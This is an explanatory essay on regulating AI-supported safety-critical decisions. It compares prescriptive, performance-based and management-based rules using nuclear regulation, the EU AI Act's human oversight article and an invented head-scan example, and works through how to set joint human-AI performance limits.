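# Performance-based assurance of AI-supported decisions in safety-critical systems

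## AI-supported decisions and the three kinds of safety rule

In performance-based assurance, a regulator sets how good a safety result must be, leaves the means open, and asks for evidence of the result. When people make safety-critical decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI), the relevant result is the decision that the people and the AI reach together.

In an AI-supported decision, an AI system supplies information, a recommendation or a default action, which a person may accept, change or reject. A doctor who reads a scan after software has marked a suspicious area makes such a decision. So does a control-room operator who lets an automatic adjustment stand.

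A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in. Both phrases describe an arrangement, which may have little to do with human involvement, meaning what people actually do to shape, check or stop a decision. Coglianese and Crum's *Leashes, not guardrails* describes a fatal example. One night in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the street 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but never determined whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. The car had a human driver on the loop, there to take over if the system failed, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone.

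### The head-scan example

A hypothetical case with invented figures helps distinguish the terms. A hospital installs an AI tool that flags possible bleeding on head scans, and a clinician decides what to report. The tool misses 5% of bleeds, and the clinician working alone misses 10%. Of 1,000 scans that show a bleed, the tool therefore misses 50 and the clinician 100.

Those figures describe the tool and the clinician separately, but the patient depends on the joint system: the clinician, the tool, the screen that shows the flag and the hospital's procedures, judged together as one decision-maker. A joint failure is a harmful wrong decision that this system fails to correct. Here, that means a scan with a bleed is reported as clear and the patient is harmed. Neither 5% nor 10% is the rate of joint failure, because the clinician may catch some of the tool's misses and may also dismiss a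 correct flag.

Much depends on how the clinician works. A clinician might study every scan in full before looking at the flag, but on a busy night the same clinician might only glance at the unflagged scans to leave more time for the flagged ones. Each pattern is an involvement mode, and both can easily occur on one shift in a hospital with a single written procedure.

Four terms that people often confuse also need distinguishing. Trust is the clinician's expectation of how well the tool will perform on a given scan. Trustworthiness is how well it actually performs on that kind of scan. Reliance is following the tool's output. A hurried clinician may do this without much trust, so researchers have to measure trust and reliance differently. Assessor's confidence is the probability that a regulator or safety engineer assigns, given the evidence, to a claim about performance, such as "this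 hospital misses fewer than 2% of bleeds".

### Prescriptive, performance-based and management-based rules

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, clearly defines two of the three kinds of rule in its *White Paper on Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999). A prescriptive requirement specifies the particular features, actions or programme elements that a design or process must include. A performance-based requirement specifies a measurable or calculable outcome and gives the licensee (the company that holds the licence) more freedom in how to reach it.

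The NRC illustrates the difference on its website with skydiving. A performance-based law might require that the parachute open above 5,000 feet, without mandating a rip-cord, an automatic activation device or any other means of opening it. Similarly, a performance-based inspector first asks whether a pump can do its job, and is less concerned with whether the maintenance technician had training.

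The white paper attaches four conditions to the performance-based approach:

- Somebody can measure or calculate the performance in question.
- Objective criteria exist for judging it, drawn from risk analysis, engineering analysis or past performance.
- Licensees have flexibility in how they meet the criteria, in a way that rewards better outcomes.
- Failure to meet a criterion, though undesirable, does not by itself create an immediate safety concern.

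The parachute example illustrates the last condition, which is easy to overlook. A parachute that opens at 4,500 feet has broken the rule, but the skydiver still has height to spare because the limit is well above the height at which opening would be too late. A missed bleed leaves no such margin for the patient, so a hospital would have to build the margin into the rate of misses it allows, setting the limit low enough that exceeding it is a warning. The NRC also accepts that a performance-based approach is not feasible for some applications because nobody can set objective criteria for them.

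A management-based rule requires an organisation to run a process for finding and controlling its own risks. In the skydiving example, the law might require each company to assess the risks of its operation and reduce the most significant causes of accidents. One company might then fit automatic activation devices, and another might train its customers better. The NRC gives this as an example of "risk-informed" regulation, a term from its own history, but the rule is management-based in form because it requires companies to look for risks and act on them, without specifying a device or an altitude.

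| Kind of rule | Skydiving | Head scans |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Every parachute must carry an automatic activation device | A clinician must approve every report |
| Performance-based | The parachute must open above 5,000 feet | The clinician and the tool together must miss no more than a stated share of bleeds |
| Management-based | Each company must assess its risks and reduce the largest | The hospital must run a programme for finding and correcting the causes of missed bleeds |

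There is disagreement about which kind suits AI. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore but requires someone to hold the other end. They argue that a regulator has to generalise, and so needs a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons the regulator understands. AI offers little of that stability because its products differ in purpose and internal design, developers change them often, and harm may come from the data, training, software or hardware. A rule that prescribes the means can therefore fail to prevent the harm. For example, if a regulator bans racial variables from a model, the model can still discriminate by using zip codes that correlate with race.

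The "guardrails" that Coglianese and Crum reject include mandatory levels of performance as well as mandatory designs, and they think it unrealistic to regulate AI as a whole through uniform performance tests. But they make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks. They write that it would be reasonable to hold an AI-assisted braking system to the same test as any other brakes. The head-scan tool is also narrow enough to test this way, since everyone can agree on what a missed bleed is. A general-purpose chatbot that the same clinician consults about anything is hard to test because nobody can list in advance the decisions on which to test it.

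Under a rule about process alone, a hospital could hold every required review, file every required document and still miss too many bleeds. To address this, a regulator can combine the kinds of rule by requiring a process and also setting a limit on the outcome. Nuclear regulation has largely relied on such combinations throughout its history.

### How nuclear regulation moved towards measured risk

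According to the 1999 white paper, to ask about risk is to ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For its first decades, American reactor regulation explicitly addressed only the first and third questions. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had too little operating experience to calculate the probability of an accident, so its engineers used deterministic analysis. They chose a set of accidents that a plant had to withstand, made pessimistic assumptions about them, and required safety systems and engineering margins to match. They also relied on defence in depth, which means layering safeguards so that safety never depends on a single one. They considered likelihood only when judging which accidents belonged in the set.

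The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first systematic attempt to estimate the probability of serious reactor accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, and Saul Levine, of the Atomic Energy Commission's staff, directed the project, which took three years and cost $3 million. They built on the fault tree, a tool from NASA and the aircraft industry. An analyst starts from a bad outcome such as a meltdown, works back through the combinations of smaller malfunctions that could produce it, and combines their probabilities. Fault trees belong to a family of methods called probabilistic risk assessment.

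The study was poorly received. The NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that limited data made the study's calculations uncertain, but the executive summary presented very low accident probabilities with a confidence that hid the uncertainty. A review committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the methodology but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk, and both occurred in the accident. The two main investigations of the accident called for wider use of probabilistic methods.

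A calculated risk is of limited use to a regulator who has not decided how much risk is acceptable, so a target had to come next. The NRC's own account of what followed, in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, is more complicated than the usual summary, which is that in 1986 the agency set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) uses the simpler version to support a proposal for a similar numerical limit in nuclear command.

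In August 1986, the Commission adopted two qualitative goals and two numerical health objectives to gauge them. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. In the same policy statement, the Commission proposed the one-in-a-million figure as a guideline for its staff to examine further.

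The statement gave no exact definition of a "large release", and the staff spent years looking for one. They tried defining it as a release that could cause an early death outside the site. By 1993 they had concluded that a frequency limit of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was meant to represent, however they defined a large release. The Commission ended the effort that June.

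For operating reactors the agency came to use other quantities, which engineers could calculate for a given plant. One is the frequency of core damage, with a benchmark of less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. Another is the chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged, with a benchmark of no more than one in ten. A plant that only just met both would suffer the two together with a frequency of

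10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year,

or once in 100,000 years of operation. In 1997 the staff proposed the same figure, 10⁻⁵, as a guideline for large *early* releases, those that occur before people nearby can get away. For reactors already running, then, the famous number gave way to ones that somebody can check. The frequency of large releases kept a role in the review of new reactors. Under a decision of 2012, a new plant changes over to the frequency of large early releases no later than when it first loads fuel.

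These figures did not replace the older rules. In 1990 the Commission judged the uncertainties still too great for numerical risk objectives to serve as licensing requirements. The NRC's policy statement *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995) called for more probabilistic analysis wherever the methods and data could support it, as a complement to deterministic analysis and defence in depth. One commenter on the draft had argued that uncertainty should not delay the use of these methods. The NRC answered that uncertainties exist under any regulatory approach, and that they come from gaps in knowledge that probabilistic methods often expose but do not create. The 1999 white paper distinguished "risk-based" from "risk-informed" regulation. Risk-based regulation would rely solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, and the Commission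 declined to endorse it because an assessment may leave out accident sequences that nobody thought of. The Commission chose risk-informed regulation, which weighs the numbers together with other considerations.

The shift is still under way. The NRC says it must include a performance-based option among the alternatives whenever it proposes a new regulation, but many of the old prescriptive rules remain in force. Part 53, a new licensing route, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. It is optional, and the two existing routes stay open. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than those routes and easier to adapt to reactors that differ from the traditional water-cooled kind. In September 2026 the agency proposed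 a broader overhaul that would also cover existing plants, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026).

For AI-supported decisions, the most awkward part of this precedent is its treatment of human performance. Estimates of core damage include human errors. But in 1987 the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, wanted a separate objective for how well a plant is operated, and had to leave it blank. The committee explained that the methods of the time mainly analysed the design of the system. Three years later the Commission agreed that good operation was vital to safety, accepted that nobody could quantify it like the other objectives, and told its staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty. Saltini and Pan concede that human and organisational factors are still difficult to handle with probabilistic methods.

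## Rules that require a human, and why they fit variable involvement badly

Nuclear regulators never managed to set a numerical goal for how well people operate a plant, and AI rule-makers have mostly avoided trying. Their rules instead require that a person take part in the decision, or at least be able to.

### From a required step to a required capability

The European Union's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a system is, contains the most detailed rule of this kind. Its *Article 14* requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. High-risk systems include safety components of products that EU law already regulates (the Act's Annex I) and systems for a list of sensitive purposes such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings (Annex III). The developer, whom the Act calls the provider, must enable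 the people who oversee the system to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor how it operates
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence contradicts it
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

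These are all capabilities that the overseer must have. The overseer must be able to override the system, for example, but the list does not require anyone to study a particular output or spend a minimum time on it. A separate article requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page also sets out a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. According to the recitals (explanatory notes) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the rule exists because of the harm a wrong match can do, and one of the two people may be the system's operator. The requirement does not apply in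 law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a wrong match in these areas can seriously harm someone.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards matter because a company that follows a published "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching requirement. By October 2026, one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management.

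Governments have made looser promises about nuclear weapons. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes two of them. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). That agreement is not specific to nuclear weapons.

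No government has fully specified which actions must be left to humans. The word "informing" in the American pledge matters because discussion of AI in nuclear command focuses on early warning, targeting and decision support, all of which come before the president's decision. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) adds that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

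British defence policy deliberately does not specify the step at which a human must be involved. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence opposed any AI-enabled weapon that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout its lifecycle. Boardman and McNeish, of the ministry's science laboratory, Dstl, discuss the policy in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, though they do not speak for the ministry. Under the policy, the level of human control varies with the context and the system's capabilities, but people must always be able to exercise judgement over the outcome. The Pentagon similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Supporters of that wording point out that "in the loop" suggests continuous contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice.

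The biometric check prescribes a step, the nuclear pledges reserve a role for humans without defining it, Article 14's list prescribes capabilities, and the British wording leaves even the capabilities to context. The later rules in this sequence adapt better to circumstances but are harder to check.

### How one rule produces several levels of safety

If the hospital with the head-scan tool requires a clinician to approve every report, how carefully the clinician reads each scan will still depend on the circumstances. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list the factors that psychologists associate with automation bias, including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, accountability for the result, screen design, workload and task complexity. The provider controls the screen design and the instructions, while the hospital controls the workload and most of the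 training. Yet Article 14 explicitly places the duty to enable awareness of automation bias on the provider alone, although Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly extend it to deployers.

Operators' skill also changes over months and years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its operators have, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same is now happening to people who supervise AI.

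Involvement may also vary with the AI's stated confidence, sometimes by design. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe conformal prediction, in which the AI proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from within the set. A rule that a person must approve every case would either forbid this arrangement or add a formal approval to the cases the system would otherwise decide alone.

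The AI's side of the decision varies as well. An image classifier with fixed settings normally gives the same scan the same score each time. A chat assistant built on a large language model usually generates each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same clinical question. Updates can change both kinds of system, and accuracy can fall even without an update, such as when the hospital buys a new scanner. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists this gradual change, called model drift, among the main difficulties of overseeing AI.

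An invented example shows how much this can matter. A tool misses 50 of 1,000 scans that show a bleed. The clinician catches 40 of those misses on a quiet afternoon, when there is time to read every scan in full, but only 10 on a busy night, when each unflagged scan gets a glance. In both cases, the clinician also wrongly dismisses 10 of the tool's correct flags. If an update then raises the tool's misses to 80, a clinician who still catches one in five on a busy night finds 16 of them.

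| Shift | Tool misses | Clinician catches | Clinician dismisses correct flags | Bleeds missed in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet afternoon | 50 | 40 | 10 | 20 (2%) |
| Busy night | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 (5%) |
| Busy night after the update | 80 | 16 | 10 | 74 (7.4%) |

A clinician approves all 1,000 reports in every row, so the hospital always follows its rule. Yet the share of missed bleeds more than triples. On the busy night before the update, the hospital misses exactly as many bleeds as it would if the tool reported alone, so the clinician's approval has no measurable effect.

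The term "in the loop" is too coarse to describe the control that the clinician has on the quiet afternoon and lacks on the busy night. Boardman and McNeish adopt six dimensions of human control that a NATO exploratory team developed, each of which is a matter of degree.

| Dimension | What it measures | In the head-scan hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | How many of the possible courses of action are open to the person | The clinician can report a bleed, report none or ask a colleague |
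| Ability to affect the system | How far the person can change its behaviour, live or by setting limits beforehand | The clinician can overrule a flag but cannot change the tool's threshold |
| Time | Whether the person has long enough to take in the information, decide and act | Minutes per scan in the afternoon, seconds at night |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether the person knows the circumstances accurately enough to choose | The clinician may or may not have read the patient's history |
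| Understanding of the system | Whether the person knows its state, the quality of its information and the grounds for its advice | The clinician may not know about last week's update |
| Ability to predict | How well the person can foresee the system's behaviour in different conditions | The clinician may not know that the tool does badly on blurred scans |

The approval rule guarantees the first dimension and part of the second. The other four can shrink almost to nothing while the clinician keeps approving reports. Article 14 covers more of the dimensions because its list includes understanding the system and interpreting its output. The list omits time, although a court might read it into the requirement that people be able to oversee the system "effectively".

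Diplomats who discuss autonomous weapons call human control nominal when people lack the time, understanding or power to make a difference. Boardman and McNeish describe nominal control as including people mainly to satisfy a policy, or to serve as a "moral crumple zone". This is the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

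The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to "solely" automated decisions without their consent. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, recounts the criticism that an organisation could escape this rule by having an employee rubber-stamp the computer's output. A working party of data protection authorities advised that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

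However, more human control on every dimension is not always safer. Conformal prediction improves accuracy by restricting the person's choices. Some aircraft manufacturers let the flight system override the pilot to prevent human error, while others let the pilot override the system. Laux notes that the European Parliament proposed adding to Article 14 that people should not interfere where doing so would increase the risk or harm performance. The final wording on intervention has no such exception.

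Live supervision is also sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish give the examples of an enemy jamming communications, a missile defence that must respond faster than a person can, and one operator with too many systems to watch. People can then control the system only beforehand, by limiting where, when and how it may act. A rule requiring approval at the moment of action would prohibit these systems or, if commanders used them anyway, lead to meaningless approvals.

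### Whether adding a person improves the decision

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest test of whether people and AI decide better together. It is now mostly of historical interest, but the pattern in its results still matters. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, of AI alone and of the two together. To compare very different tasks, the study used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores.

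On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = 0.64). The pattern is similar on the busy night in the hospital, where the clinician with the tool misses half as many bleeds as the clinician would alone, but does no better than the tool.

The average combines opposite results. Working together, people and AI outperformed either alone where people were better than the AI at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). The combination showed losses on decision tasks and had significantly better results on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. A person adds value by knowing when to follow the AI and when to overrule it, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging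 when the AI is wrong.

These effect sizes should not be applied to current systems, which are far more capable than those in experiments published by mid-2023. If the split has persisted, though, improvement in AI weakens the accuracy case for requiring a human, because more tasks now fall on the side where adding a person made results worse. That is an inference from the older data, which measured average performance, while safety often depends on rare, severe errors. A reviewer could slightly lower average performance and still stop the worst mistakes.

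How demanding a test is also matters. Gaube and colleagues, a group of 20 researchers from several disciplines, define effective oversight by its result: harm becomes less likely and less severe. They distinguish three ways to achieve this, in increasing order of difficulty:

- Handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence.
- Error detection, in which a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them.
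- Synergy, in which the person relies on the AI so appropriately that together they outperform either alone.

The meta-analysis's main result concerns synergy, and a person who adds no synergy might still take over competently when the software crashes. Sterz and colleagues likewise call the evidence on oversight mixed. Operators found automated systems' errors in some studies but followed wrong outputs or overrode correct ones in others. Remedies such as training and displayed confidence scores helped inconsistently.

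Work from 2026 has turned to AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little direction. An agent that writes software may edit files, run programs and call other tools, and it typically asks its user's permission for some of these actions. The user has to pursue the original goal, judge each step, foresee its consequences and keep track of the plan, usually while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Mitchell and colleagues collect evidence that users in this position develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. In one study they cite, experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

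Each of those approvals satisfies a rule that a human must authorise the action. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop in which careless approvals may reinforce a model's poor work, because developers commonly train models on human responses.

However, this position paper draws on other people's studies, some of which are early or rely on users' self-reports, and it does not measure how many harmful actions tired users let through. It makes a good case that approval gets worse with repetition. How quickly and how much it gets worse are still open questions, and the answers probably differ a lot between a programmer with a coding agent and an air traffic controller.

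Some people accept all of this and conclude that the fixed steps should be stricter. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion piece from the US National Defense University, describes five levels of military autonomy. At the second level, the AI ranks the options, which shapes the commander's view before deliberation begins. By the third, the human role tends to become passive monitoring, which Annett and Giordano consider insufficient. Their remedies include mandatory human checkpoints whenever a situation crosses a defined threshold of escalation. They offer no data showing that a commander at such a checkpoint would do better than a user with approval fatigue, but checkpoints that come rarely, at moments everyone recognises as serious, may well avoid the worst of that fatigue.

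### What fixed rules protect

Fixed rules have a better defence than their record on accuracy suggests, because accuracy was only one reason for having them.

Rules that require a human assign responsibility. If the hospital misses 2% of bleeds, it complies with a 2% limit, but 20 of every 1,000 patients with a bleed still go home with a clear report, and any of them may fairly ask who decided. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective only with enough causal power over the system and its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They also argue that the first three together are sufficient for moral responsibility. A rule that secured all four conditions would therefore provide an effective overseer who could justly answer for the decision, whereas a rule that secures only the overseer's presence creates a crumple zone,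 in which that person takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

An inspector can also check a fixed step easily. For example, the records should show whether two people separately verified the match. The inspector can also confirm that a stop button works before the first patient arrives, when no failure rate exists yet.

Laux and Ruschemeier show that a duty concerning the quality of human judgement is much harder to enforce. Awareness of automation bias is a state of mind, and a single bad decision rarely proves that bias caused it, because the bias is a tendency that shows only over many decisions. Re-running the situation as an experiment would probably be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might check, for example, whether the time stamps on a series of approvals leave room for any real attention. A limit on outcomes avoids having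 to establish what the clinician was thinking, but it requires enough cases to estimate a rate, and someone who eventually learns the right answer to each.

A later scan or a post-mortem can reveal a missed bleed, but in some fields nobody ever learns whether a decision was correct. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, for example, only another legal procedure can test the outcome of a legal procedure. Hiring is an intermediate case. Suppose a provider declares its software fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The software then picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, and fails the test because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. It would have passed with one more woman selected, so a human overseer may reasonably doubt that so few cases show unfairness. The overseer must also apply EU discrimination law, which has relied more on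 context and judicial judgement than on statistical thresholds. Computing a failure rate from the provider's definition would therefore apply a fixed threshold to a question that the law leaves to people.

People may care who makes a decision as well as how good it is. Laux lists legitimacy, accountability, dignity and autonomy among the reasons for human oversight. He and Ruschemeier suggest that Article 14's emphasis on automation bias, and not on the opposite tendency to distrust machines, might reflect a choice to tolerate some human error in order to keep power from shifting to AI systems. That trade-off is more attractive for asylum claims than for brain scans, where most patients would presumably care more about whether a bleed is found than about who finds it.

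Nuclear command offers the strongest case for a fixed rule. Su and colleagues note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train an AI system well. There have also been too few to estimate from experience how often a president and an AI adviser would jointly misjudge one. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. One case proves little about officers in general, but it illustrates the kind of judgment that defenders of human control hope to preserve.

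### Whether a performance rule can replace them

Fixed rules protect several interests, and responsibility is the easiest of these to secure in another way. A rule can hold an organisation and its named executives answerable for results without placing a person in every decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggested in May 2026 that overall accountability matters more than a human in the loop. A hospital's medical director could similarly answer for the rate of missed bleeds. This would change what patients learn, since they would know who chose the procedure for such scans but may never learn of a person who judged their own scan.

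For the head-scan tool, a performance limit could replace the rule that a clinician approve every report, to the extent that the rule exists to catch bleeds. The hospital might show that it misses fewer bleeds when clinicians skip the clearest scans and spend the time on doubtful ones. It would still need someone with the authority to overrule the tool or switch it off, and someone answerable to the patient. Those fixed requirements are much closer to the capabilities in Article 14 than to a rule that clinicians approve every report.

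The biometric check is harder to replace. A limit on the rate of false matches would be useful because it would show whether the second person catches errors or merely repeats the first person's agreement with the machine. But a low average rate does little to help someone whom the police wrongly stop. The law has reason to guarantee that person individual scrutiny whatever the average is, so the performance rule should accompany the fixed one.

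In nuclear command, a performance target can only accompany the fixed rule requiring a human, and only in part. Engineers can test a warning system's rate of false alarms in simulation and set a limit on it. But the decision to launch fails the NRC's condition that missing a performance target must not create an immediate safety concern. Any numerical limit like the one Saltini and Pan propose would therefore have to apply to the systems that inform the decision, together with safeguards that leave time to correct them. Officials from states without nuclear weapons have worried that even a principle of human control might legitimise a human decision to use them, and states dropped the principle from the updated version of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI. A published failure rate would probably trouble those officials more, since it would imply a tolerable frequency of mistaken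 launches.

EU law may end up combining the two kinds of rule through the word "effectively". Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard, which a provider should not meet merely by telling overseers that automation bias exists. On that reading, the Act already contains a performance requirement, though without a numerical threshold. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. The harmonised standards could steer providers towards either kind of test, but the standard on human oversight was still unfinished in October 2026.

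## Writing a performance requirement for people and AI together

Before a hospital can replace its approval rule with a limit on missed bleeds, it must decide what counts as a miss, whose misses count and under what conditions. It also needs a baseline for comparison, a threshold, a stated degree of confidence and perhaps separate limits for some patients. Any of these choices can change whether the hospital passes. The hospital's figures below are again invented.

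### What to count, and where

The limit exists to prevent harm, but harm can take weeks to appear and depends on much more than the scan. If the hospital misses a bleed, the patient may recover anyway, or a nurse may notice the symptoms in time. The hospital would therefore probably count scans that show a bleed but that it reports as clear, since it can establish those sooner.

The hospital then has to decide whether to set its limit on missed bleeds as a percentage of all scans or of scans that show a bleed. Suppose it takes 10,000 head scans a year and 1,000 of them show a bleed. A 4% limit would allow it to miss 400 bleeds, or 40% of them, if the limit applied to all scans, but only 40 if it applied to scans that show a bleed.

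A hospital could meet a limit on misses by reporting a bleed on every scan, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. A correct report may be useless if it arrives the next morning, so late reports should count as misses.

An AI system can cause harm outside the task it performs. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), describes an AI system that identifies turbine maintenance a nuclear plant could skip. Less maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine shutdowns, which would also shut down the reactor and put unnecessary demands on its safety systems. Counting the AI's errors about turbine parts might not reveal this. In the hospital, frequent false alarms could similarly make surgeons slower to respond to real ones.

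After choosing what to count, the hospital must specify which joint system it is judging. The same tool with a different sensitivity setting, or with less experienced clinicians, is a different joint system. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the September 2026 conclusions of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator. The Commission concluded that the same AI product can do better in one hospital than in another, and that its results depend partly on local data, staff and working practices. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, argues that asking whether a model is safe is necessary but not enough. Hospitals also need to ask whether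 the people using it are doing so safely in that particular place and for that particular purpose.

This makes responsibility hard to assign, because nobody controls the whole joint system. The manufacturer cannot promise that the hospital will have enough staff at night, and the hospital cannot retrain the model. According to HTN, the National Commission wants contracts to set out both parties' risk controls and regulatory commitments, partly so that frontline staff do not carry the full burden once a product is in use. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants a way to identify which version of a device is in use. Without one, a hospital could easily attribute an earlier version's results to the updated tool.

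The requirement must also state the operating conditions: which scanners, which patients, what hours and how much work. The nuclear regulators give the example of a camera system that an operator has trained to detect fire in an auxiliary building and then moves to a room with safety equipment. Its earlier record may not carry over. The head-scan hospital faces the same problem between afternoon and night. It misses 2% of bleeds on quiet afternoons and 5% on busy nights. If 60% of bleeds arrive at quiet times and 40% on busy nights, the overall rate is

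0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 5% = 3.2%.

A trial run only in the afternoon would give a result of 2%. The hospital also needs a rule for cases outside the stated conditions. For example, if the developer trained the tool only on adults' scans, clinicians should read children's scans without it.

### The comparison and the threshold

A requirement can compare performance with that of an unaided clinician, with the hospital's previous practice, or with an absolute limit, and the choice affects which results pass. Suppose a clinician working alone misses 10% of bleeds, and the hospital missed 6% before it bought the tool, when a second clinician rechecked some scans. The worst result so far, 7.4% on a busy night after the update, is better than the unaided clinician's but worse than the hospital's previous practice. If the limit is 4%, even the result for the ordinary busy night fails.

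Coglianese and Crum argue that any assessment should start from the status quo, since AI will make mistakes and what matters is how serious they are compared with the mistakes of existing systems that depend on people. That makes previous practice a better basis for comparison than the unaided clinician, because few hospitals rely on one person with no checks. But a limit set relative to unaided human performance can become easier to meet over time, because clinicians who have used the tool for years may become worse at reading scans without it. A limit set relative to a hospital's own record would also be lenient if that record was poor.

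A limit set as an absolute frequency does not shift over time, though it can penalise a hospital that receives unusually difficult cases. The NRC's health objectives are a useful compromise because they derive a limit from a comparison, setting it at 0.1% of the risk that people already face. The hospital could likewise measure its previous practice once, before introducing the tool, and set a fixed limit below 6%.

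How far below 6% to set the limit is partly a decision about cost. A limit of 2% would require afternoon staffing levels at night, and a hospital cannot determine from statistics whether that is the best use of its money. A limit of 4% leaves a margin below 6%, the rate at which patients as a group are no better off than before. If the rate rises above 4%, the hospital must investigate and correct the cause, and if it reaches 6%, the hospital suspends the tool. This satisfies the NRC's condition that missing a limit should not create an immediate safety concern, at least for patients as a group.

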